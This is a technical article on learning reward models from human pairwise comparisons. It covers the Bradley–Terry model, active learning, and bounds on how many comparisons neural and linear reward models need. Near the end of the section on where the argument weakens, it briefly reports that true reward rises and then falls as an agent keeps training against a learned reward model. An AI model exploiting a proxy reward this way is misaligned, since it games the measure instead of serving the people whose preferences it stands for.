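# Why neural network reward models need many human comparisons, and how low-dimensional preference models reduce the number

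## Reward models, comparisons and active learning

A reward function gives each outcome, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, a number for how much a person values it. Engineers need one for reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. In a game, the score can often serve as the reward function. For most of what people want from machines, nobody has written the function down, so engineers approximate it with a reward model fitted to people's judgements. A common form of judgement is the comparison, in which a person looks at two outcomes and picks the better one. Today the reward model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights (its parameters) that a computer tunes until the output fits the data. Each comparison takes a person a few seconds or more, so it matters how many a network needs and whether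 choosing the questions carefully can reduce that number.

### Why people compare

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula based on its sensor readings, but it is not clear which formula would work. A rough one, such as a reward for every object that leaves the camera's view of the table, could lead the robot to push the plates onto the floor. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, also point out that rewards designed by hand have to be designed separately for each task, so the work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

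People could demonstrate a task instead of comparing attempts at it, but *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer. It also cites driving studies in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. People could also give numerical scores, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In simulated robot control, their networks also learned much better from comparisons than from the true numerical totals, although in Atari games neither was consistently better.

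Comparisons are convenient, but each one carries very little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection in one clip and slows down in another. The viewer's choice between them yields at most one bit, as much as a single yes-or-no answer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

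People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how answers depend on rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of outcome A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the person has a 50% chance of picking either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance of picking the better outcome is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' Elo points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

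To fit the model, a computer looks for the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). With n comparisons, where w is the outcome the person chose and l the one they rejected, that means making this loss as small as possible:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

Suppose the model currently places A one unit above B. The pair adds 0.31 to the sum (with natural logarithms) if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The training step then raises the chosen option's reward relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer, which is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. An answer that the model already predicted with 99% confidence hardly changes the weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accurately describes the procedure as logistic regression on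 reward differences, so the statistics of the problem have long been well understood when r is a simple function.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. In language modelling, where a person compares two responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt changes nothing, so these comparisons can't show whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. Researchers fix the zero by convention. Bıyık and colleagues, for example, set the reward of one arbitrary point to zero. Comparisons do provide information about the size of a difference, but only because people are inconsistent. Someone who always picked the better outcome would reveal the order of the outcomes but not the gaps between them.

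*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This agreement rate is a different quantity from the 73% in the example above. If two people share one reward function and each picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to p of about 84%, or a reward difference of about 1.6. This is a rough guide, because reward differences vary between pairs and the labellers surely did not share exactly the same reward function.

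The model makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in that number matters, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. Real comparisons often violate these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues addressed one problem by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since a tired labeller can press the wrong key even when one option is much better. Bıyık and colleagues replace the logistic curve with the probit model, a very similar curve based on normally distributed noise, but this choice doesn't affect what follows.

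### Reward models for robots and for text

For a robot, the outcome is a trajectory, the sequence of situations it passes through and the actions it takes. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the reward network was small, with two layers of 64 units each. It took the observation and action at one moment and returned one number, the reward for that moment. Each clip lasted a second and a half, or 15 to 60 moments depending on the task, and the sum of its rewards went into the Bradley–Terry formula. Each human answer compared two clips, so training had to divide one answer among as many as 120 separate rewards. For Atari games, the input was four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all.

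Current robot models are far larger. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and trains it further on more than a million trajectories. Part of that training uses comparisons, but nobody had to judge them specially. The program pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video with a copy that partly runs backwards, so the better of the two is known in advance.

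For a language model, the outcome is a response to a prompt. To build the reward model, engineers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which scores possible next words, with one that returns a single number. The InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters. To speed up collection, the researchers asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that the network overfitted (it learned the sample and not the pattern) when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking are therefore worth less than 36 independent comparisons, so the total number of pairs can mislead.

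*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss. That figure overstates the human labelling, because people verified only a small part of the data and language models did most of the labelling and filtering. A newer type of reward model outputs its judgement as text instead of a single number, and *RRC* (2026) counts these types as the two mainstream designs. The mathematics here applies to the single-number type.

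### The active learning loop

Somebody who draws questions at random will waste many of them on pairs whose answer the model could already predict. Active learning means choosing each next question from what the model has learned so far. In its most common form the loop has four steps:

1. The program holds a pool of possible questions, that is, pairs nobody has compared yet. Pools grow fast: 1,000 trajectories make 499,500 pairs.
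2. An acquisition function gives each candidate pair a score for how useful its answer would be, and the program takes the pair with the highest score.
3. A person answers. In many experiments a simulated person stands in, answering from a reward function that the researchers know.
4. The program updates the reward model with the answer and returns to the pool, until the budget of questions runs out.

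Random questioning is the same loop without the scoring, which makes it the natural baseline.

The effectiveness of active learning depends almost entirely on the acquisition function, which scores the candidate questions. One early proposal, volume removal, favours questions for which the current model predicts either answer with about equal probability. Two almost identical clips also meet this criterion, but comparing them provides no useful information. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model, avoids this problem because it also favours questions that the person can answer with confidence. Other functions are designed to find the single best behaviour rather than map the whole reward function. With all of them, the program plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard).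 If the program picks several questions at once to reduce the person's waiting time, it has to enforce some variety, because the highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical.

These methods all need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Ideally, this is the posterior, the probability distribution over reward models given the answers so far. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance to the next car, the posterior covers only a few weights, and a computer can sample from it with little computation. The APReL library assumes a reward of this sort, and according to its paper, the assumption is common because it keeps the Bayesian calculation tractable. For neural networks, the usual substitute is to train a few networks separately and give high scores to questions on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues used three networks.

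### Two meanings of "high-dimensional"

People often say that neural reward models need so much data because the problem is "high-dimensional". The word can refer to the input dimension, which is the number of quantities the reward depends on, or to the parameter count, which is the number of weights in the network. These two numbers can be very different.

A reward model can have far more parameters than input dimensions. In a game from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot arm plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and each user values the targets differently. The speed and angle of the shot determine where the ball goes, so the input dimension is 2. A weighted sum of speed and angle cannot express every possible ranking of the targets. To keep the reward linear, a designer would have to supply more features, for instance the distance to each target, which would require eight weights. A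 network of the size that Christiano and colleagues used for their simulated robots, with two inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, would have 4,417 parameters, even though the game and the user's preferences are the same.

The argument for needing many labels depends on whether "high-dimensional" refers to the input or to the parameters. A large input dimension makes the reward function itself harder to learn, because there are more regions where the reward could differ unexpectedly. Unless one assumes something about how regions relate, a comparison in one region gives little information about another. Any flexible method would have this difficulty, whether or not it uses a neural network. Any difficulty from a large parameter count comes from fitting the model. Many different settings of the weights produce the same rewards, so fitting 4,417 parameters need not require learning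 4,417 separate things from the user.

A large parameter count certainly makes it harder to keep track of uncertainty about the weights. The simplest posterior, a bell-shaped one, needs a covariance matrix, which is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The table has 64 entries for eight weights, 19.5 million for the mini-golf network, and about 36 billion billion for a 6-billion-parameter language model.

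For language models, even the input dimension is hard to define, because nobody can list all the quantities that an essay's value depends on. One substitute is the length of the vector in which the network summarises the prompt and response just before it outputs the reward. A table compiled by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives lengths from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. LLaMA 7B, which has some 7 billion parameters, has a length of 4,096. This length is the relevant dimension if only the last layer has to be learned from people. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* likewise state that, in active learning for language models, the error depends on the dimension of the last-layer features that the data actually exercise, not on the full parameter count.

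### The claim of 2020

In the introduction to the mini-golf paper, Bıyık and colleagues write that linear rewards are not expressive enough. Neural networks and kernel functions (which compare outcomes by similarity) would be more flexible, but they add so many parameters that this "prohibits (or renders useless the advantage of) active learning algorithms". Bıyık and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a flexible model without a fixed list of weights. This addresses the parameter count but does not reduce the input dimension, and they note in a footnote that the number of input features must stay small for computational reasons. Their simulations compare Gaussian processes with a linear model and include no neural network, so the claim about neural networks is an assumption that the paper does not test.

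The claim that neural network reward models need many human comparisons combines three claims. The first is that a reward function that can take any shape over many inputs needs many comparisons, because each comparison gives at most one bit of information. The second is that a network with more weights needs more labels. The third is that, with so many weights, active learning can do no better than choosing questions at random. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, the mini-golf reward has two inputs regardless of which model is used to fit it, and a network could need thousands of labels but still need far fewer with well-chosen questions than with random ones.

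The claim about questions also has a weaker and a stronger version, which the brackets in the quotation combine. "Prohibits" means that nobody can calculate the scores. A better approximation can change that, and to some extent one has. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) notes that the earlier information-gain method used low-dimensional models because it has to sample from the posterior. It then applies the same score to neural networks by tracking uncertainty in a small subspace of the weights. Biyik co-wrote both papers. "Renders useless" is the stronger claim, since it would hold even if the scores could be computed instantly. Testing it means counting how many labels a network needs with chosen questions and with random ones.

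## How many comparisons a continuous reward function needs

A counting argument proves that learning a reward function that can take any shape over many inputs requires an enormous number of comparisons, even if the learner chooses the best possible questions. However, the proof assumes that reward functions can be highly irregular, and people's actual preferences may be far more regular.

### Counting the possible conclusions

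Suppose a learner asks n yes/no questions and then estimates the reward function. There are 2^n possible sequences of answers, so a learner that follows a fixed rule can produce at most 2^n different estimates. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers, because the number of possible sequences stays the same. University of Washington's *Lecture 17* presents the same argument as a binary tree, with a question at every fork and a hypothesis at every leaf. Telling M hypotheses apart takes M leaves, so some path through the tree has at least log₂ M questions.

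There are infinitely many continuous reward functions, so the learner has to accept some error ε. The number of questions it needs then depends on the covering number N(ε), which is the smallest number of estimates such that every possible reward function is within ε of at least one of them. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) proved that a learner with a fixed rule and a free choice of yes/no questions needs exactly log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up. That many are enough because the learner can list the N(ε) estimates and rule out half of those remaining with each question. They wrote about learning sets, but they note that the theorem holds for any measure of distance, so it applies to reward functions too.

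Comparisons are a narrower kind of question, so for them log₂ N(ε) is only a minimum, and the true number can be much larger.

### A cube full of bumps

Suppose d numbers describe each outcome, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that the outcomes fill the cube [0,1]^d. Suppose also that the reward has slope at most L, meaning that moving a distance s through the cube changes the reward by no more than L × s. The learner wants to know the reward difference between any two outcomes with an error smaller than ε. A lower limit on the number of answers follows in six steps:

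1. Divide each axis into m equal parts. This splits the cube into m^d cells with sides of length 1/m.
2. Put a bump in every cell. The reward is 0 at the cell's walls and changes steadily to either +ε or −ε at its centre.
3. Check the slope. The centre is 1/(2m) from the nearest wall, so the slope of the bump is 2mε. This respects the limit as long as m is at most L/(2ε).
4. Count the functions. Each cell can have either sign, whatever the others have, so there are 2^(m^d) of them.
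5. Take any two of these functions. They have opposite signs in at least one cell, so the reward difference between that cell's centre and its wall is +ε for one function and −ε for the other. No single estimate is less than ε away from both.
6. Every function therefore needs its own estimate. Since n answers allow only 2^n estimates, n must be at least m^d, which is (L/2ε)^d.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, m is 10. The number of answers needed is then at least 10 for a reward with one input, 100 for two inputs, and 10^10, or ten billion, for ten inputs. At five seconds per answer, a person could finish the two-input case in about eight minutes, but the ten-input case would take nearly 1,600 years without a break.

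The learner needs just as many answers even if it only has to get the order right for every pair of outcomes that differs by ε or more, because changing the sign of a bump also changes the order of the centre and the wall. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put outcomes in the right order, since an agent looking for the best outcome will find the same one whether the rewards are accurate or only correctly ordered.

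Letting the learner fail sometimes also barely reduces the number of questions. Kulkarni and colleagues show that even a learner that may be wrong half the time needs only about one fewer. If the signs of the bumps are random, for example, a learner that is one answer short has to guess the last sign and would be right half the time. Allowing some wrong signs in every estimate helps more, but a learner that may get a tenth of them wrong still needs about 53% as many answers, which is 5.3 billion for ten inputs.

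For the bumps, comparisons are as good as any other yes/no question, because comparing each centre with its wall reveals every sign in m^d answers. For other reward functions they are much worse. *Lecture 17* gives a "needle in a haystack" example, in which only one of many positions has a positive label and the learner can do no better than check them one by one. The same difficulty arises with a reward that is zero everywhere except for a single peak in one of the ten billion cells. A learner that could ask whether the peak was in a given half of the cube would need only 34 questions. A comparison between two points covers at most two cells, so finding the peak could take billions of comparisons.

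### Limits on slope and curvature

This result requires the learner to know a numerical limit on how steep the reward can be. Without that limit, the bumps could be arbitrarily narrow, m could grow forever, and no finite number of answers would be enough. Continuity alone doesn't provide a limit, because a continuous function can still climb very steeply over a very short distance.

According to Sun and colleagues, estimating separate scores for N unrelated items takes on the order of N log N comparisons. That is feasible for a public arena where people compare chatbots. One such arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In the data for a reward model, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. This is too few to score each response separately, and separate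 scores wouldn't help predict the reward of a new response anyway. The reward model has to apply what it learns from some responses to others, which only works if similar responses have similar rewards.

Stronger smoothness assumptions reduce the number further. Suppose the reward has β derivatives and the highest-order one is bounded. A bump of width w can then be at most roughly w^β high, so a bump of height ε needs a width of about ε^(1/β). The number of cells, and with it the minimum number of answers, grows as (1/ε)^(d/β). In *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) cite a result with the same exponent, but for the number of weights a network needs to approximate such a function rather than the number of labels.

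With ten inputs and a limit on slope only (β = 1), halving ε multiplies the minimum number of comparisons by 1,024. With two derivatives it multiplies the minimum by 32, and with five by 4. These factors show how fast the minimum grows as ε shrinks, but not how large it is at a given ε. If the limit of 1 applies to curvature instead of slope, the same bump construction at ε = 0.05 fits only one cell along each axis, and the minimum is one comparison. At ε = 0.0005 it fits 11 cells along each axis, or about 26 billion cells for ten inputs. A smooth reward function can therefore need few comparisons for a moderately accurate estimate but impractically many for a very accurate one. Nobody knows how many derivatives people's preferences have, or what limits apply to them.

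### A linear reward with ten weights

If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, the learner has only ten numbers to find. Suppose the weight vector has length at most 1, so it lies in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1. To find the weights to within ε, the learner can cover this ball with smaller balls of radius ε and identify one that contains the weight vector. Each small ball has ε^10 times the volume of the large ball, so covering the large ball takes at least (1/ε)^10 small ones. A standard volume argument shows that (3/ε)^10 are enough.

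At ε = 0.05, this gives between 20^10 and 60^10 balls, or about 43 to 59 bits. The comparison with the cube is slightly unfair because small errors in the weights can add up to a larger error in the reward difference between opposite corners. If the reward difference between any two points of the ten-dimensional cube must be accurate to 0.05, the upper figure rises to about 76 bits, which is still far below ten billion.

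The number of inputs is an exponent in the total for the bumps, but it only multiplies the logarithm of 1/ε for the linear reward. With ten inputs, halving ε multiplies the total for the bumps by 1,024 but adds only ten bits for the linear reward. The linear reward's total grows more slowly because every comparison provides information about weights that apply everywhere. If a person prefers the faster of two otherwise identical drives, a linear model applies the same preference to all drives. In the bump example, an answer about one cell provides no information about any other.

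### Noisy answers

All these numbers assume that people's answers are always right. When they are not, an answer carries less than one bit. In the information-gain formula that Zhou and Biyik use, the value of a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward function. If both answers look equally likely in advance, the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If the person picks the better option only 75% of the time, the uncertainty that would remain is

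H(0.75) = −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

The answer therefore carries about 0.19 bits, so it takes at least 5.3 such answers to get one bit. An accuracy of 84%, which is a rough inference for InstructGPT's labellers, gives 0.37 bits per answer. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labellers answer correctly when one language model writes both responses and the responses' rewards follow a bell curve. They get between 67% and 84%, depending on the spread of the rewards and the labellers' skill. At 67%, an answer carries only about 0.09 bits.

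Under the Bradley–Terry model the bumps are much harder still to learn, because their rewards are so close together. At ε = 0.05 no two points differ in reward by more than 0.1, so the person picks the better one at most 52.5% of the time. An answer then carries at most 0.0018 bits, and it takes about 555 of them to get one bit. The minimum numbers of answers for L = 1 and ε = 0.05 are then roughly as follows:

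| Inputs | Always right | Right 75% of the time | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 100 | 530 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5,300 | 560,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 53 billion | 5.6 trillion |

For small ε, a Bradley–Terry answer about the bumps carries at most about ε²/1.4 bits. Halving ε therefore cuts this maximum to a quarter and also increases the number of cells. If only the slope is limited, the number of answers needed grows as (1/ε)^(d+2) rather than (1/ε)^d.

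Noisy answers can reveal more than the order of outcomes, which is all that perfect answers reveal. The numbers in the "always right" column are therefore a minimum that perfect comparisons alone can't achieve for reward functions in general.

### Rates for random questions

The counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed. Statisticians have also worked out how quickly the error falls when a learner draws its data at random. In nonparametric regression, which fits a function of unknown shape to noisy measurements, the best possible error after n measurements shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)) for a function with β derivatives. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2+d/β) measurements. For β = 1 the exponent is d + 2, the same as for the bumps with Bradley–Terry noise. The 2 comes from the noise and the d/β from the number of cells.

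The rate for yes/no labels is the same when nothing limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely. In this case, Zhu and Nowak give (1/ε)^(2+d/β) as the number of labels needed for randomly drawn questions, and choosing the questions does not improve the rate. *Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (Awasthi, Dann and colleagues, 2021) quotes a more general formula from earlier work, which also reduces to n^(−β/(2β+d)) under the same condition. Both papers measure how much more often the learner predicts the wrong label than the best possible predictor would, which isn't quite the same as the error in a reward.

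Sun and colleagues prove a version for neural networks trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Their network receives an embedding, a list of d numbers that summarises a prompt and a response, and returns a reward. They first bound the error in the predicted probabilities, using a measure based on logarithms, and show that it falls at least as fast as

n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how rare near-certain preferences are, with a higher α meaning that they are rarer. The error in reward differences is the square root of this over most of the embedding space. At α = 1 that gives n^(−β/(2β+d)), the ordinary regression rate. At α = 0 it is slower: with ten inputs and β = 1, the number of comparisons that guarantees an error of ε grows as (1/ε)^22 instead of (1/ε)^12. Although each comparison involves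 two embeddings, the rate depends on d and not on 2d, because the same network scores both.

The theorem assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit, which nobody can guarantee for a large network, and that the size of the network grows with the data in a particular way. It also treats the embedding as given. Sun and colleagues take the theorem as a theoretical justification for Bradley–Terry reward models. It shows that the estimates converge, but not why the models work with realistic amounts of data. With an embedding of length 4,096, as in LLaMA 7B, and β = 2, halving the error would multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2^2050, a number with 618 digits. If reward models for text learn anything useful from thousands or even millions of comparisons, people's preferences must be much simpler than the theorem requires.

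With linear rewards, the error falls much faster as comparisons are added. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that with d features and n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weights have an error of at most a constant times √(d/n), plus a small term that depends on the confidence required. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, whatever the number of features, compared with more than 4,000 times as many for the ten-input reward with β = 1. They also prove a matching lower bound on how far the resulting choices fall short of the best ones, so no method can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

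That constant can be large if the range of possible rewards is wide, because a comparison with an obvious answer reveals little about the weights. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, raising the limit on the size of the rewards from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by nearly 900. The formula gives an upper bound, so the real increase may well be smaller. The linear rate also depends on having the right features in advance. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take these features from the second-to-last layer and assume they stay fixed, although they note that the InstructGPT researchers also trained the layers that produce them.

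### Where the argument weakens

The counting argument is correct, but it covers every function within the slope limit, including functions made of billions of unrelated bumps. A person with such preferences would like one driving speed, dislike a slightly higher one and like the next one again, with no pattern. The Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues took 28,224 numbers as input, so the bump calculation with ten cells per axis would require 10^28,224 answers. Christiano and colleagues still trained usable reward models on such images, so they clearly didn't face the worst case.

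Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee for a neural network includes a term for the complexity of the function on the data at hand. The term is small when the function follows the main patterns that the network picks up in the data. They expect it to be small in practice, but in the worst case it is so large that they describe learning with their method as hopeless. The same network can therefore need few labels to learn one person's preferences and far too many to learn another's, and nobody can tell which from the number of inputs alone.

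Real outcomes may fill only a small part of the cube, which could reduce the number of comparisons needed. A video of the mini-golf robot contains thousands of pixel values, but if only speed and angle vary, the possible videos form a two-dimensional surface in the space of pixel values. Only the cells that this surface passes through matter, and their number grows with the square of m. Zhu and colleagues remark that meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface, but they don't measure its dimension. Even if the dimension were 10, far below 4,096, the bump argument would still imply that billions of answers are needed.

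The reward itself may also consist of simple parts. If ten inputs each contribute separately, the learner has to find ten functions of one input instead of one function of ten. To keep the total error below 0.05, it might learn each part to within 0.005. With L = 1 for each part, this takes 100 cells per part and about 1,000 answers in total. If only two of the ten inputs matter, there are 45 possible pairs, so finding the right one adds only about 5.5 bits to the 100 needed for a two-input reward. Learning from comparisons may take more answers than this, for the same reason that comparisons are bad at finding a single peak, but far fewer than ten billion. However, it is hard to know whether the reward has such a structure. A model that assumes separate contributions cannot learn that somebody likes high speed on an empty road but hates it in traffic, however many comparisons it gets.

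Finally, an agent may not need an accurate reward for the whole cube. If it will only ever choose among 1,000 known outcomes, it can find the best one with 999 perfectly reliable comparisons and sort them all with roughly 8,500, regardless of the number of inputs. Awasthi and colleagues likewise aim for accuracy only on the data at hand.

This is convincing for a fixed list of outcomes, but in reinforcement learning the agent searches for outcomes with a high estimated reward, and it can reach ones far from any that people have compared. The √(d/n) error of Zhu and colleagues is an average over the directions in which the compared outcomes differ, so the estimate can be accurate on the data and badly wrong elsewhere. In their example with four actions, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward gets at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best action would give,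 however many comparisons it has. They connect this with other researchers' observation that the true reward first rises and then falls as training against a reward model continues. Lowering the estimates for rarely compared actions avoids the failure in their example, but it keeps the agent close to what people have already judged.

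## How network size affects the number of labels

The minimum from the counting argument depends on the number of inputs and on how steep the reward can be. It does not depend on which network engineers fit to the answers, so the common claim that bigger networks need more labels needs a separate argument. Awasthi and colleagues, for example, claim in their introduction that the need for labelled data grows significantly as networks become more complex. Classical learning theory supports this, but most experiments with reward models suggest the opposite.

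### VC dimension

The classical measure of a model's flexibility is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, such as a network whose positive outputs count as "yes". Such a model shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some setting of the weights reproduces all the labels. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set the model can shatter. A straight line can separate three points in all eight ways if they don't lie in a row, but it can't separate any four points in all 16 ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

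Suppose a model can shatter V inputs and a learner has seen the labels of half of them. However the other half are labelled, some setting of the weights fits all V labels, so the known labels do not restrict the remaining predictions. For example, a model that can represent every reward in the cube full of bumps shatters the m^d cell centres. In general, the number of labels needed to guarantee good predictions in the worst case grows in proportion to V.

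The main results of *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) show how V depends on the size of a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Among such networks with W weights and L layers, the largest V is at most a constant times W × L × log W and at least a smaller constant times W × L × log(W/L). Doubling the number of weights therefore slightly more than doubles the largest possible V.

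V can exceed the number of weights, because a single weight can store many labels. To prove the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues write the labels of several inputs as the binary digits of one number, for example 0.10110 for yes, no, yes, yes, no. The network uses this number as a weight, and its later layers extract the digit for the current input. Any labelling of these inputs can be produced by changing the digits.

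### A network with 5,377 weights

The reward networks of Zhou and Biyik had two hidden layers of 64 units. Two of their simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, describe their state with 17 numbers. With 17 inputs and one output, such a network has

(17 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 5,377 weights.

With three layers (the output counts as one), W × L × log₂ W is about 200,000. Bartlett and colleagues also give an upper bound without unknown constants. For ReLU networks it is

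V ≤ L + S × log₂(4eR × log₂(2eR)).

S is the sum, over all layers, of the number of weights up to and including each layer, which gives 1,152 + 5,312 + 5,377 = 11,841. R is the sum of the layer numbers of all the units, which gives 64 + 2 × 64 + 3 = 195. The bound is about 170,000.

In the standard theory, if some setting of the weights predicts every answer correctly, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of V/ε labels, or 1.7 million for a 10% error rate. If the answers are noisy, coming within ε of the best possible error rate takes on the order of V/ε² labels, or 17 million for ten percentage points. At five seconds each, 17 million answers would take 2.7 years without a break. These estimates leave out constant factors and the fact that a comparison runs the network on both outcomes, which changes V somewhat but not its order of magnitude.

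Zhou and Biyik trained networks of this shape on 60 comparisons from a simulated person, plus eight initial ones. In one series of runs, the networks assigned a typical probability of 75% to 80% to the person's actual answers on new comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions stayed good when they enlarged the networks without adding comparisons.

The 68 answers contain at most 68 bits, so they cannot determine 5,377 weights. A huge number of weight settings must fit them equally well, and some of those settings surely predict new answers badly. The classical guarantee must hold for the worst of these settings and the worst possible selection of inputs. Training produces one setting, which is very unlikely to encode a list of labels in the binary digits of a weight. The bound of 170,000 may also be far too high for this network, because the matching lower bound applies only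 to networks that Bartlett and colleagues constructed to prove it.

### The size of the weights and the bias of training

For a linear reward, the size of the weights can matter more than their number. Suppose the feature vector has Euclidean norm at most R and the weight vector has Euclidean norm at most B. A textbook bound on the number of labels needed for an error of ε is then on the order of (BR/ε)². Adding features doesn't raise this bound if B and R stay the same.

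A similar argument applies to a network whose weights stay close to their starting values θ₀. For small changes, the reward of an outcome x is approximately

r(x) ≈ r₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where r₀ is the reward before training and g(x), the gradient, lists how strongly each weight affects the reward of x. The network then behaves like a linear reward with one feature per weight. If two outcomes have nearly the same gradient, training cannot raise the reward of one without raising the reward of the other by about as much.

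The complexity term in Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee relies on this approximation. They collect the function's values on the data in a list h and compute √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where the matrix H records how similar the network's gradients are at each pair of data points. In the linear approximation, this is the shortest distance the weights have to move to reproduce h. Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of values across the data, and its eigenvalue measures how easily the network can produce that pattern. The weights have to move ten times as far to reproduce a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 as to reproduce an equally large one with eigenvalue 1.

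Gradient descent, the usual training method, also learns the easy patterns first. When it minimises squared errors with a step size of 0.5, ten steps leave 0.1% of the error in a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 95% of the error in one with eigenvalue 0.01. If training stops early, the network has learned mostly easy patterns. In many networks these are smooth, simple functions of the inputs.

Awasthi and colleagues define H for an infinitely wide network, which has infinitely many weights. The complexity measure can therefore be small even when W × L × log W is infinite.

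Large language models also learn some easy patterns first. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two answers on an internet forum had received more votes. Very early in training, a model was right for 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but for only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. After that, its accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose only with the logarithm of the number of training pairs on the second. A bias towards simple patterns therefore reduces the number of labels needed where people's preferences follow those patterns, but learning the exceptions can still take a great many labels.

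### Effective dimension

Effective dimension measures how many directions in the space of weights the data actually involve. A comparison of A and B depends on the weights only through the difference between the two gradients, z = g(A) − g(B). The version that Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use is in essence

d̃ = log det(I + cM), where M = Σ zzᵀ / w.

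The sum runs over all pairs of options available in the rounds so far, and w is the number of units in a hidden layer. The factor c is κ/λ, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences and λ sets the penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. Verma and colleagues print the formula with input features, but the matrix has the right size only for gradients.

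If M has eigenvalues m₁ to m_p, one for each of the p weights, the formula becomes

d̃ = log(1 + cm₁) + … + log(1 + cm_p).

A direction in which the options do not differ adds log 1, which is zero, to d̃. Suppose cm is 1,000 in ten directions of the 5,377-weight network and 0.0001 in the rest. The ten directions add 69.1 (with natural logarithms) and the other 5,367 together add 0.5, so d̃ is about 70. If cm were 1,000 in every direction, d̃ would be about 37,000.

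The amount of data also limits d̃. With 60 pairs, at most 60 of the 5,377 eigenvalues can be nonzero, and adding weights doesn't raise that limit. As comparisons accumulate, d̃ grows slowly if they repeat the same few directions and quickly if each one adds a new direction.

### Neural-ADB

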